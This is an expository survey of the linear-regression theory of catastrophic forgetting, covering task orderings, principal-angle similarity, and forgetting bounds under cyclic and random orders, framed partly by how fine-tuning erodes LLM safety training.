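# Worst-case task orderings and task dissimilarity in the theory of catastrophic forgetting

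## What forgetting means and how the linear theory models it

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a machine learning model's performance on earlier tasks after the model is trained on a new one. It is one of the main problems of continual learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with models whose data arrive in sequence. Keeping the old data and training on them again each time is an obvious remedy, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* that this takes a great deal of computation and storage and may raise privacy problems. Much of the field therefore looks for ways to train on little besides the new data.

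Large language models can also forget their safety training. A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and a customer then fine-tunes it, continuing its training on a smaller dataset to make it better at a particular job. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a sequence of two tasks, the developer's safety data followed by the customer's data. How much of the first task can training on the second make the model forget, and does any theorem limit that amount?

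Exact answers exist for linear regression, about the simplest model that forgets. Much of this theory goes back to Evron, Moroshko and colleagues' *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022). They argue that theorists should settle the linear case before moving to more complex models, and that any linear result also applies to neural networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where a very wide network trains as if it were linear in its weights.

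### Tasks, orderings and solution spaces

A linear model takes an input $x$ with $d$ features and predicts the number $w^\top x$, where $w$ is a vector of $d$ adjustable weights. A task is a dataset consisting of a matrix $X_m$, whose rows are the inputs, and a vector $y_m$, with one target for each row. Learning the task means finding weights with $X_m w = y_m$. Evron and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector for a car that engineers can drive in only one country at a time. Each country is a task because the landscape changes, even though the detector's job stays the same.

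Researchers choose where one task ends and the next begins, and the choice affects the result. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small student network to imitate another network whose weights drifted smoothly along a path. They divided the same path into different numbers of tasks, keeping the total amount of training constant. With more tasks, the student did worse on parts of the path that were unlike the final task and better on parts that resembled it.

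A task ordering is the rule $\tau$ that fixes which task $\tau(t)$ the model trains on at step $t$. The ordering may be fixed, with each task appearing once in a set sequence, cyclic, with the same sequence repeating, or random, with a task drawn at every step. A greedy ordering chooses each next task by comparing the candidates with what the model has just learned, for instance by taking the most dissimilar one. Order also matters in practice. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two language models on three harmless tasks in all six possible orders and found that the loss of safety varied with the order.

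The theory assumes that the model is overparameterized, which means that it has more adjustable weights than a task's data can pin down. Formally, the rank of $X_m$ is smaller than $d$. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the task perfectly, and together they make up its solution space

$$W_m = \{\, w : X_m w = y_m \,\}.$$

The other assumption is joint realizability, which means that at least one weight vector fits every task in the collection perfectly, so the tasks' solution spaces share a point. The shortest such vector, $w^*$, is the solution that someone with access to all the data at once might hope to find. Below, the model's error is the gap between its current weights and $w^*$. If a "teacher" is the true weight vector that generates a task's targets, joint realizability means that a single teacher could have produced the targets of all the tasks.

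### Training as projection

Training starts from $w_0 = 0$. At each step, gradient descent runs on the current task alone until the loss on it reaches zero, and the resulting weights are the starting point for the next task. Out of the infinitely many solutions, gradient descent reaches one in particular. Each gradient step changes the weights by some combination of the task's own input vectors, so it never moves them in a direction about which the task's data carry no information. The weights therefore end at the point of the solution space nearest to where they began:

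$$w_t = w_{t-1} + X_{\tau(t)}^{+}\left(y_{\tau(t)} - X_{\tau(t)} w_{t-1}\right),$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, a generalized inverse that exists for any matrix. Joint realizability allows one to replace $y_{\tau(t)}$ by $X_{\tau(t)} w^*$. Subtracting $w^*$ from both sides then leaves

$$w_t - w^* = P_{\tau(t)}\,(w_{t-1} - w^*), \qquad P_m = I - X_m^{+}X_m .$$

The matrix $P_m$ is an orthogonal projection that removes the part of the error along the task's input directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Training on a sequence of tasks amounts to applying one such projection after another to the initial error $-w^*$. Numerical analysts have long used the same procedure, called the Kaczmarz method, to solve systems of linear equations.

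With two weights, the model can be drawn in the plane, where each setting of the weights is a point. If tasks consist of a single example, each task gives one equation in two unknowns, so its solutions form a line, which is perpendicular to the task's input vector. Joint realizability means that all the lines pass through $w^*$. Training on a task projects the current point perpendicularly onto that task's line.

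Let $w^* = (0.6, 0.8)$. Task 1 has the input $(1, 0)$ and the target 0.6, and task 2 has the input $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the target 0.96. Starting from the origin, training on task 1 moves the weights to $(0.6, 0)$, and training on task 2 then moves them to $(0.984, 0.288)$. The model now fits task 2 exactly, but it predicts 0.984 on task 1 instead of 0.6, a squared error of about 0.147. Yet the distance to $w^*$ has shrunk at every step, from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. In this theory, a model can get worse at an old task while its weights get steadily closer to a solution of all the tasks. This can happen here because the loss on task 1 depends only on the error in the first coordinate of the weights, while the distance to $w^*$ depends on the errors in both. If training continues to alternate between the two tasks, each further step multiplies the distance by 0.8, and ten more steps reduce it to about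 0.07.

### How to measure the loss

Evron and colleagues define the forgetting after $k$ steps as the average squared error of the current weights over all the tasks trained on so far:

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \left\| X_{\tau(t)} w_k - y_{\tau(t)} \right\|^2 .$$

Each task had zero loss when training on it ended, so its current loss equals the rise in its loss since then. The average includes the latest task, whose loss is always zero, so in the example $F(2)$ is half of 0.147, or about 0.074.

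Papers measure forgetting differently, so their numbers need converting before they can be compared. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same authors, adds a factor of ½ to the loss, which would make the same example 0.037. Experiments with classifiers usually use accuracy instead of loss. The measure that Wang and colleagues describe takes the best accuracy the model ever had on each old task, subtracts its current accuracy on that task, and averages the differences over the old tasks only.

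Two features of the definition matter for safety training. First, the theory measures forgetting on the examples the model trained on earlier, whereas a safety test normally uses harmful requests that were not in the training data. Second, the definition averages over tasks, so it can hide a severe failure on one of them. If a model loses one task out of ten completely and keeps the other nine, its forgetting is a tenth of the forgetting on the lost task. Someone studying refusals needs the figure for that task alone.

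To make the worst case meaningful, Evron and colleagues fix the scale. No input matrix may stretch a vector (its largest singular value is at most 1), and $w^*$ has length at most 1. Under joint realizability this puts a ceiling on forgetting:

$$F(k) \le \|w_k - w^*\|^2 \le \|w_0 - w^*\|^2 = \|w^*\|^2 \le 1 .$$

The first inequality holds because matrices of this size cannot magnify an error, and the second because a projection never lengthens a vector. Evron and colleagues also construct long sequences of tasks whose forgetting comes arbitrarily close to 1, so no smaller bound holds for every sequence. The value 1 depends on the scaling and the starting point. With inputs of size up to $R$ the bound becomes $R^2\|w^*\|^2$, and with a different starting point it depends on the distance from that point to $w^*$. At any scale, the initial error limits the forgetting, however many tasks follow.

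The worst-case forgetting of an ordering $\tau$ is the largest $F(k)$ that any collection of tasks satisfying the assumptions produces under $\tau$. An ordering is called catastrophic if this value does not go to zero as $k \to \infty$.

The technical sense of "catastrophic" can differ from the everyday one. A cyclic ordering can cause a lot of forgetting on the first pass through the tasks and still not count as catastrophic, provided that the worst case fades to zero with repetition. An ordering whose worst case settled at 0.01 would count, though few practitioners would mind it. The limit also has little bearing on a customer who fine-tunes a model once, since then $k = 2$. For that customer, the useful quantity is the loss after two steps.

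### Three ways for tasks to differ

Tasks may differ in their inputs, and principal angles measure how far apart the input directions of two tasks are. The inputs of a task span a set of directions, the row space of $X_m$. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector from one row space and a unit vector from the other. Each later angle is the smallest one among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until the smaller space is used up. Two planes in ordinary space that cross along a line have a first angle of 0 and a second angle equal to the tilt between them. An angle of 0 means a shared direction, and 90 degrees means perpendicular directions. In the two-weight example the only angle is about 37 degrees. Principal angles don't depend on the targets. In the setting of Evron and colleagues, where one $w^*$ fits every task, one task disturbs another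 because their input directions overlap.

Tasks may also differ in their teachers. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) measures task similarity by the distance between the tasks' optimal models, which are the teachers' weight vectors. Two teachers can differ without any conflict between the tasks. Suppose task 1 has the input $(1,0)$ and the teacher $(1,0)$, while task 2 has the input $(0,1)$ and the teacher $(0,-1)$. The weights $(1,-1)$ fit both datasets perfectly, because each dataset constrains a different weight. This is common with few examples and many weights, because if the input vectors of all the tasks together are linearly independent, then for any targets there is a weight vector that fits them.

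A later task may also be opposed to an earlier one, with the same inputs but opposite labels ($X_2 = X_1$ and $y_2 = -y_1$). In the plane, the solution spaces are then two parallel lines, for example the lines on which the first weight equals 0.6 and −0.6. They never meet, so there is no common solution $w^*$. Training on the opposed task still moves the weights to the nearest point on the new line, but without a common solution from which to measure the error, the argument for the ceiling of 1 fails at its first step. Joint realizability rules such tasks out. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues note that the assumption excludes cases in which new tasks contradict old ones, where forgetting may even be beneficial.

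The opposed task also shows that whether two tasks are "dissimilar" depends on the measure. Its inputs are the same as the old task's, so every principal angle is 0 and the two tasks are identical by that measure. But its teacher can be $-w$ where the old one was $w$, which is as far apart as two teachers of that length can be.

Both situations occur in fine-tuning. A customer who uploads arithmetic problems trains the model mostly on inputs that were not in the safety data, while one who uploads harmful requests with compliant answers trains it on much the same inputs with the answers reversed. Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, and say that harmful examples add a further threat because they conflict with what the model learned before.

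Researchers use "similarity" for all three kinds of difference, often without specifying which they mean. Korte and colleagues observe that benchmarks usually define tasks by their data, such as which classes they contain, while much of the theory that makes quantitative predictions about forgetting uses measures of similarity inside the model, such as gradient overlap. Findings that seem to conflict are often about different quantities.

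*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) measures a task's similarity to the first task by the number of classes they share, and forgetting rose steadily as that number fell. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) creates the second task by randomly rotating part of the first task's input space, and the tasks are less similar when the rotated part is larger. Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity, but only when the model was sufficiently overparameterized. In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, sharing more classes reduced forgetting when there were two tasks, but when there were four, forgetting increased if the first two shared more classes. The paper notes that studies which find intermediate similarity to be worst define similarity differently than it does.

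Not every dispute comes from differences in vocabulary. In 2021, Doan and colleagues also worked with the angles between input directions, but they concluded that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound. They give an example of two tasks, the first wholly contained in the second, where Doan and colleagues' bound allows a forgetting of ¼ but the true value is zero.

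## Two tasks: why half-similar tasks interfere most

For two tasks, Evron and colleagues calculate forgetting exactly in terms of principal angles. They find that compatible tasks interfere most when their inputs are moderately similar.

### The loss after two steps

Take the two-weight example again, but let the two input vectors, both of length 1, stand at any angle $\theta$ to each other. The solution lines of the two tasks then cross at $w^*$ at the same angle. Training on task 1 leaves the weights at some distance $a$ from $w^*$, and training on task 2 multiplies that distance by $\cos\theta$. The loss on task 1 is now the square of the distance from the weights to task 1's line, and that distance is $\sin\theta$ times the distance to $w^*$. Hence

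$$L_1 = a^2\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta = \frac{a^2}{4}\sin^2(2\theta).$$

In the earlier example $a = 0.8$, $\cos\theta = 0.8$ and $\sin\theta = 0.6$, and the formula gives 0.147, as before.

The factor $\cos^2\theta$ is the share of the squared error that remains after training on task 2, and $\sin^2\theta$ is the share of that remaining error that becomes loss on task 1. When the angle is small, nearly all the error remains, but it causes little loss on task 1 because weights that fit task 2 almost fit task 1 too. When the angle is close to 90 degrees, almost all the remaining error becomes loss on task 1, but very little error remains. The product is largest at 45 degrees, where both factors are ½.

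Larger tasks have several principal angles. The input directions of the two tasks then split into separate planes, one for each angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and training works in each plane as it does in the two-weight case. The loss is largest when all of the error lies in the plane whose angle gives the largest product.

Evron and colleagues also prove that the model still fits task 1 perfectly after training on task 2, whatever the targets, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees, or equivalently when $X_1P_2P_1 = 0$. At 0 degrees, training on task 1 has already determined the weights along the shared direction, and task 2 requires the same values there, so they don't change. At 90 degrees, training on task 2 changes the weights only in directions that don't affect task 1's predictions. They note that this fits experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, who found little forgetting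 in overparameterized networks when two tasks were either very similar or very distinct.

Partial overlap does not by itself cause forgetting. Suppose a model has six features, task 1 uses features 1 to 3, and task 2 uses features 3 to 5. The principal angles are 0, 90 and 90 degrees, so the model forgets nothing, although the tasks share only one of their three features. Forgetting can occur when some principal angles lie strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, for instance when task 1 depends on feature 1 alone and task 2 on the sum of features 1 and 2. Even then, the model forgets nothing if $w^*$ lies in the span of task 1's input directions, because training on task 1 takes the model to $w^*$ and training on task 2 then changes nothing.

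### Repeating the pair

Now let training alternate between the two tasks, and count $k$ steps in all, with $k$ even. Each step after the first multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by $\cos\theta$ again. Since $a$ is at most 1 and the average over two tasks halves the loss on task 1, Evron and colleagues obtain

$$F(k) \le \tfrac12 \max_i \left\{ (\cos^2\theta_i)^{k-1}\,(1-\cos^2\theta_i) \right\},$$

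where the maximum runs over the non-zero principal angles. The bound is tight: if all the non-zero singular values of $X_1$ equal 1, some choice of targets reaches it. For a pair of tasks with a single angle it gives the following values.

| Angle | One pass ($k=2$) | Five passes ($k=10$) | Fifty passes ($k=100$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7° | 0.0050 | 0.0046 | 0.0018 |
| 18.4° | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.0000015 |
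| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0005 | about 0 |
| 80° | 0.015 | about 0 | about 0 |

The worst angle satisfies $\sin^2\theta = 1/k$. It is 45 degrees after one pass, about 18 degrees after five and under 6 degrees after fifty. When the angle is wide, each projection removes much of the error, so a few passes nearly eliminate it. Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at the start, but each projection barely shrinks the error, so the forgetting stays almost the same long after it has nearly vanished for other pairs. Evron and colleagues accept Doan and colleagues' conclusion that more similar tasks are riskier, but only after many repetitions.

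Putting the worst angle into the bound gives the worst case over all pairs of tasks,

$$\frac{1}{2k}\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{k-1} \approx \frac{1}{2e(k-1)},$$

which goes to zero, so alternating between two tasks is never catastrophic in the technical sense. The approximation suits long training. At $k=10$ it gives 0.020 where the exact value is 0.019, but at $k=2$ it gives 0.18 where the exact value is 0.125.

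The weights may take far longer to reach $w^*$. At 5.7 degrees, 37 per cent of the squared distance can remain after 100 steps, while the loss on task 1 is below 0.004. Evron and colleagues show that no bound on the distance to $w^*$ holds for all pairs of tasks, because the angle can be arbitrarily small. A bound on forgetting holds for all pairs, because a small angle slows the weights but also keeps their remaining error from adding much to the loss.

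### What a single later task can undo

After one pass the forgetting is at most 1/8. Task 2 has zero loss, so the loss on task 1 is at most 1/4, where the scaling puts the largest possible loss at 1. This is the situation of the customer who fine-tunes a model once, provided that some setting of the weights fits both the developer's data and the customer's. In general units, the limit is

$$L_1 \le \tfrac14\,\|X_1\|^2\,\|w_1 - w^*\|^2,$$

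where $w_1$ is the weight vector after task 1 and $w^*$ the joint solution nearest to the starting point. The damage depends on how far the weights still are from a joint solution when training on task 2 begins.

The limit of 1/4 applies to the loss on a fixed scale, not to the share of its learning that the model loses. The loss reaches exactly 1/4 only when $w^*$ is perpendicular to every input of task 1. The targets of task 1 are then all zero, so the untrained model already fits them and learns nothing from training on task 1. For a case where the model does learn something, let $w^* = (0.1, 0.995)$, let task 1 have the input $(1,0)$ and the target 0.1, and put task 2's input at 45 degrees to it. The untrained model has a loss of 0.01 on task 1. Training on task 1 brings this loss to zero, and training on task 2 then raises it to 0.2475, about 25 times its value before any training. The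 harm a compatible later task can do, relative to what the model learned from the earlier one, has no upper limit.

This result also doesn't extend to two later tasks. If the solution lines of three tasks lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the loss on the first task can reach 0.42 after training on the other two, because each projection turns the error by only 30 degrees and so removes less of it.

### Similarity and spare dimensions

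The worst case over all pairs of tasks may not resemble a typical pair. Benchmarks often create a second task by randomly changing the first, such as by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear version of this. Task 1 may have any data matrix $X$ with rank $r$, in a model with $d$ weights. Task 2 has the same targets and the inputs $XO$, where $O$ randomly rotates a random $m$-dimensional subspace and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. The fraction $\alpha = m/d$ measures dissimilarity. Overparameterization is $\beta = 1 - r/d$. It is 0 when the inputs span every direction, so that only one weight vector fits the task, and approaches 1 when they span very few.

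Goldfarb and colleagues average the final loss on task 1 over the random rotations, take the worst $X$, and divide by $\|X\|^2\|w_1\|^2$. This unit depends on what the model learned from task 1, so an untrained model scores at most 1. They find

$$\begin{aligned}\alpha\big[\,2 &+ \beta(\alpha^3-6\alpha^2+11\alpha-8) + \beta^2(-5\alpha^3+22\alpha^2-30\alpha+12)\\ &+ \beta^3(5\alpha^3-18\alpha^2+20\alpha-6)\,\big]\end{aligned}$$

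plus a term that shrinks like $1/d$. Without that term, the formula gives these values:

| Share of directions that task 1's inputs span ($r/d$) | A quarter rotated | Half rotated | All rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 1/10 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.12 |
| 1/100 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

In the first three rows, the model forgets more as more of the space is rotated. The half-rotated task causes the most forgetting only in the last row. By this formula, a complete rotation causes less forgetting than a half rotation only when the inputs of task 1 span less than about a twentieth of the available directions.

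At the extreme $\beta = 0$, the formula reduces to $2\alpha$. Each task has a single solution, so training on task 2 replaces $w_1$ with a rotated copy of itself. On average, a share $\alpha$ of the squared length of $w_1$ lies in the rotated subspace. A randomly rotated vector is on average perpendicular to the original, so the average squared distance between the old and new weights is $2\alpha$. After a complete rotation ($\alpha = 1$), the model can do twice as badly on task 1 as an untrained one.

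At $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$. Take a task with one input $x$ of length 1 and target $y$. In high dimensions, the cosine $c$ between $x$ and its rotated version is close to $1-\alpha$. After task 1 the model predicts $y$ on $x$ and $cy$ on the rotated input. Training on task 2 must add the missing $(1-c)y$ on the rotated input, which changes the prediction on $x$ by $c$ times as much. The error on task 1 is therefore $c(1-c)y$, which is largest when $c = 1/2$, an angle of 60 degrees between the two inputs. The forgetting is then 1/16. The limit of one quarter is in different units, so 1/16 does not tighten it.

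The top row of the table seems to conflict with Evron and colleagues' result that 45 degrees is worst. Goldfarb and colleagues explain the difference by the randomness of the rotation. In two dimensions, a completely random rotation turns a vector by 45 degrees on average, ignoring the vector's sign, so the "most dissimilar" task is only moderately dissimilar. In many dimensions, a random rotation gives nearly perpendicular vectors, which don't interfere. A second difference is that a joint solution exists with high probability only when $d$ is at least $2r$, and below that the one-quarter limit doesn't apply.

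Spare dimensions help most when task 2 is very different from task 1, because they let task 2 use separate directions. When half of the space is rotated, forgetting stays near 1/16 no matter how many dimensions we add.

### Tests in neural networks

Goldfarb and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits and letters. They shuffled only the pixels inside a central square, and varied the side of the square from 0 to the full 28 pixels. They trained a small fully connected network, 400 units wide, on up to four such tasks in sequence and averaged the results over ten runs. Forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, which means that between a third and three quarters of the pixels were shuffled. They then repeated the experiment with narrower networks, 20 units wide for digits and 40 for letters, which could still fit the training data. The peak in forgetting flattened,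 and completely shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones. This trend agrees with the formula, though they caution that network width and $\beta$ are different quantities. They also acknowledge the criticism that permutation tasks are easy and represent a best case for real-world problems.

The image experiments measured error on test images, but the formulas above concern the loss on the training examples. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) bounds the loss on new examples for two tasks related by a complete random rotation. The inputs are noisy, high-dimensional views of a few hidden features that determine the targets. The paper also bounds the ratio of forgetting to how much the model learned from task 1, a comparison that the one-quarter limit does not make. If there are many more examples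 than hidden features, this ratio is at most of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $p$ the number of observed features, so it vanishes as the model grows. However, the constants are so large that the bound on the final loss is lower than an untrained model's loss only with more than about 9,000 observed features per example and 5,000 examples per hidden feature. The theorem is therefore evidence for the trend but gives no usable estimate for a particular model.

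In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers of increasing width under two ways of scaling the weights and learning rates. Wider networks forgot less under the scaling that leads to the NTK regime, where the network's internal features barely change during training, but not under a scaling that keeps the features changing at any width. The study also found that strong feature learning helped only when the tasks were highly similar.

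Evidence on the hump is mixed. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) models tasks by the features a network represents internally. In this model, tasks with no features in common interfere least, and tasks that share features but represent them in misaligned directions interfere most, which is close to the tilted planes of the linear theory. *Formalizing Forgetting* instead measures similarity by the distance between the tasks' best solutions, and its bound on forgetting never falls as the tasks become less similar. Its experiments with overlapping classes agree with that bound, but four other tasks came between the pair, unlike in the two-task setting.

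*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents that learn by trial and error on tasks at three levels of complexity. At two of the levels, average forgetting rose as tasks went from moderately similar to more different, whereas the linear theory with ample spare dimensions predicts that it falls. At the third level, similarity made no difference. The study found no statistically significant effect of similarity on its own and concluded that similarity and complexity affect forgetting jointly.

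## Forgetting bounds for repeated and random task orders

A fixed sequence of compatible tasks can bring forgetting arbitrarily close to 1, but only if the tasks are arranged carefully. Evron and colleagues also study orderings of $T$ tasks that are not chosen to cause forgetting. These include cyclic orderings, such as data that follow the days of the week, and random orderings, for which they study the expected forgetting. Under both, worst-case forgetting goes to zero as training continues, so neither is catastrophic in the technical sense.

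### Training on a task as one gradient step

The bounds rest on a simple fact about projections. Training on a task moves the weights perpendicularly onto its solution space, so by Pythagoras the squared distance to $w^*$ falls by exactly the squared length of the move. Under the scaling of Evron and colleagues, the loss on a task is at most the squared distance from the weights to its solution space. The loss just before training on a task is therefore at most what the training takes off the squared distance to $w^*$. That squared distance starts at 1 or less and never grows, which gives

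$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left\|X_{\tau(t)}w_{t-1}-y_{\tau(t)}\right\|^2 \le \|w^*\|^2 \le 1$$

for any ordering and any number of steps.

This sum bounds the loss on the next task, but forgetting is measured on earlier tasks. The bound therefore helps with forgetting only if earlier tasks are also likely to come next. Every earlier task returns within $T$ steps under a cyclic ordering and may be the next draw under a random ordering, but none returns in the sequences where forgetting approaches 1.

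For tasks with several examples, this procedure is the block Kaczmarz method applied to one large linear system containing the equations of all the tasks. Each step solves one task's block of rows.

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues went a step further and connected the procedure to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, in which each step follows the gradient of the loss on a randomly chosen part of the data. They replace the loss on task $m$ by

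$$f_m(w) = \tfrac12\left\|X_m^{+}(X_m w - y_m)\right\|^2,$$

which is half the squared distance from $w$ to the solution space. Its gradient is the vector that leads from the nearest solution to $w$, so one gradient step of size 1 lands exactly on that solution. A whole training run on the true loss, however many small steps it takes, thus ends at the same point as a single step on $f_m$. In the two-weight example of the first section, task 1 has $f_1(w) = \tfrac12(w_1-0.6)^2$, whose gradient at the origin is $(-0.6, 0)$, and one step leads to $(0.6, 0)$, as before. Earlier work had established this link only for tasks with a single example.

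A random ordering is therefore ordinary SGD, so theorems about SGD can apply to forgetting. Few of them did at first, because most required a step size well below 1 or concerned the average of the weights over all steps, whereas continual learning uses a step size of 1 and keeps the final weights.

### Cyclic orders

For three or more tasks and more than $T$ passes through them, Evron and colleagues prove that the worst-case forgetting lies between

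$$\frac{T^2}{24ek} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left\{\frac{T^2}{\sqrt{k}},\ \frac{T^2(d-r)}{2k}\right\},$$

where $k$ counts the steps and $r$ is the largest rank of any task.

The proof asks what one further pass would do. Let $M = P_T\cdots P_1$ be the effect of a full pass, so that $n$ passes turn an initial error $u$ into $M^n u$. The next pass would lower the squared distance to $w^*$ by

$$\Delta_n = \|M^n u\|^2 - \|M^{n+1}u\|^2 .$$

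Task 1 comes first in that pass, so its current loss is at most what the first step removes, which is at most $\Delta_n$. The weights reach the solution space of task $m$ after $m$ moves, whose squared lengths sum to at most $\Delta_n$. The route's length is therefore at most $\sqrt{m\Delta_n}$, and the loss on task $m$ is at most $m\Delta_n$. The loss on task $T$ is zero because the model has just trained on it. Averaging over the tasks bounds forgetting by $\frac{T-1}{2}\Delta_n$.

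The last step is to bound $\Delta_n$. For a given initial error, the drops $\Delta_0, \Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$ telescope to the difference between the first and last squared distances, so they add up to at most 1. The average drop over $n$ passes is therefore at most $1/n$, but the latest drop could exceed the average. Evron and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the drops for $d$ perpendicular initial errors. This combined drop never increases from one pass to the next, so the latest one is no larger than the average. The combined squared distance is at most $d-r$ after one pass, since the largest task alone removes $r$ directions. Hence $\Delta_n \le (d-r)/n$, and substituting $n = k/T$ gives the second upper bound. A different telescoping sum gives $\Delta_n \le 2\sqrt{T/n}$, which leads to the bound $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ and does not involve the number of weights.

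With ten tasks, $T^2/\sqrt k$ falls below the ceiling of 1 only after 10,000 steps (1,000 passes), and below 0.1 only after a million steps. The lower bound is about 0.014 at 110 steps, the shortest training the theorem covers in this case. Kong and colleagues (2023) later proved an upper bound of order $T^3/k$, which is smaller than $T^2/\sqrt k$ throughout the theorem's range, ignoring constants. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Schliserman and Koren (2026) report that Yu and Diakonikolas have since found tight bounds for the cyclic method.

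Forgetting on a particular collection of tasks can be much lower than the worst case. With the three solution lines at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the loss on the first task can reach 0.42 after one pass. The forgetting, averaged over the three tasks, is then 0.19, and each further pass multiplies it by 0.14. After four passes it is about 0.0005, compared with an upper bound of 0.375.

Forgetting can fall slowly over long cycles, however. Suppose that 128 solution lines cross at $w^*$, spaced evenly over a half-turn, and the model trains on them in order of angle. Each step turns the error by 1.4 degrees and removes 0.06 per cent of its squared length, so after ten passes, or 1,280 steps, the forgetting can still be 0.23. If the model instead trains on a randomly drawn line at each step, the squared error halves on average, and ten steps bring the expected forgetting below 0.001. Evron and colleagues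 ran a similar comparison with 128 tasks in two dimensions, chosen to match their lower bound for cycles, and random ordering again led to less forgetting.

### Random orders

The first bound for random orderings, from 2022, was $9(d-r)/k$, where $r$ is now the average rank of the tasks. It does not depend on the number of tasks, but it grows with $d-r$, the number of directions that an average task leaves unconstrained. If $d-r$ is a million, the bound is uninformative until nine million steps. Overparameterized models have many unconstrained directions, so the bound was weakest for the models the theory was meant to describe. Evron and colleagues suspected that the dependence on dimension could be avoided.

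The sum of losses above suggests why. Because the next task is drawn at random, the expected loss averaged over all $T$ tasks is at most the expected fall in squared distance at the next step. These falls add up to at most 1, so their average over $k$ steps is at most $1/k$. A model that stops at a random step therefore has an expected loss of at most $1/k$. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, prove a bound of $1/(k+1)$ for stopping at a random step and for averaging the weights over all steps.

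The final weights are harder to analyse because the expected loss can rise during training. For example, suppose $w^* = (0.38, -0.92)$ and the two tasks have inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. The untrained model's average loss over the two tasks is 0.146, and it rises to 0.213 after one step on either task.

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved the first bound for the final weights that depends on neither the dimension nor the number of tasks, at a rate of $k^{-1/4}$. They also proved bounds that shrink like $1/k$ but grow with the square root of the spare dimension or of the total rank of the tasks. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, improved the dimension-free rate to $k^{-1/2}$ and asked whether a faster rate was possible. Dereziński and Dong reached $k^{-3/4}$, and then $1/k$ in a second paper, *How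 AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026). The $1/k$ rate cannot be improved, because two suitably chosen tasks already produce forgetting at this rate.

Dereziński and Dong compare $k+1$ steps of training with the same steps minus one. The draws are independent, so the shortened sequence has the same distribution as $k$ ordinary steps, whichever step is missing. The expected fall in squared distance at step $k+1$ therefore equals the expected difference in final squared distance between the shortened and full sequences, averaged over the $k+1$ choices of missing step. These differences add up to at most 3 for any projections in any order, so their average is at most $3/(k+1)$. Most of the proof establishes the constant 3, using a tool from complex analysis. They credit the proof to two AI models. Gemini Deep Think suggested a link to functional analysis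 but supported it with a theorem that did not exist, and ChatGPT Pro then found a valid proof, which Dereziński and Dong checked themselves.

The theorem bounds the expected loss of task-by-task training, averaged over all tasks, by $3/(k+1)$. Forgetting averages the loss over only the tasks already seen, weighted by how often they came up. A lemma of Evron, Levinstein and colleagues relates the two quantities and, combined with the theorem, bounds expected forgetting by $8/k$, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Schliserman and Koren derive the same $1/k$ rate by a different method, which also covers smooth convex losses other than the squared error, and they apply it to forgetting in classification. Refusing or answering a request is closer to classification than to regression, but the general bound contains the factor $1056\ln^3(ek)$ and is uninformative until after more than ten million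 steps.

Forgetting can vanish even if old tasks never return. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues also consider a random ordering without replacement, in which each task appears once, in shuffled order. They bound the forgetting after $k$ tasks by $7/(k-1)^{1/4}$. Their loss includes a factor of ½, so forgetting is at most ½, and the bound drops below this maximum only after more than 38,000 different tasks. The bound covers the same task collections that a model can forget almost completely under a carefully arranged order.

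### Penalties on changing the weights

Before the $1/k$ result for plain training, a modified procedure had already reached that rate. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, add a penalty to the loss of the current task, so that step $t$ minimizes

$$\tfrac12\left\|X_{\tau(t)}w-y_{\tau(t)}\right\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda_t}{2}\left\|w-w_{t-1}\right\|^2 .$$

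The penalty keeps the weights close to where they were, so the model no longer fits the new task exactly. For a task with one input of length 1, training moves the weights only a fraction $1/(1+\lambda_t)$ of the way to the solution space.

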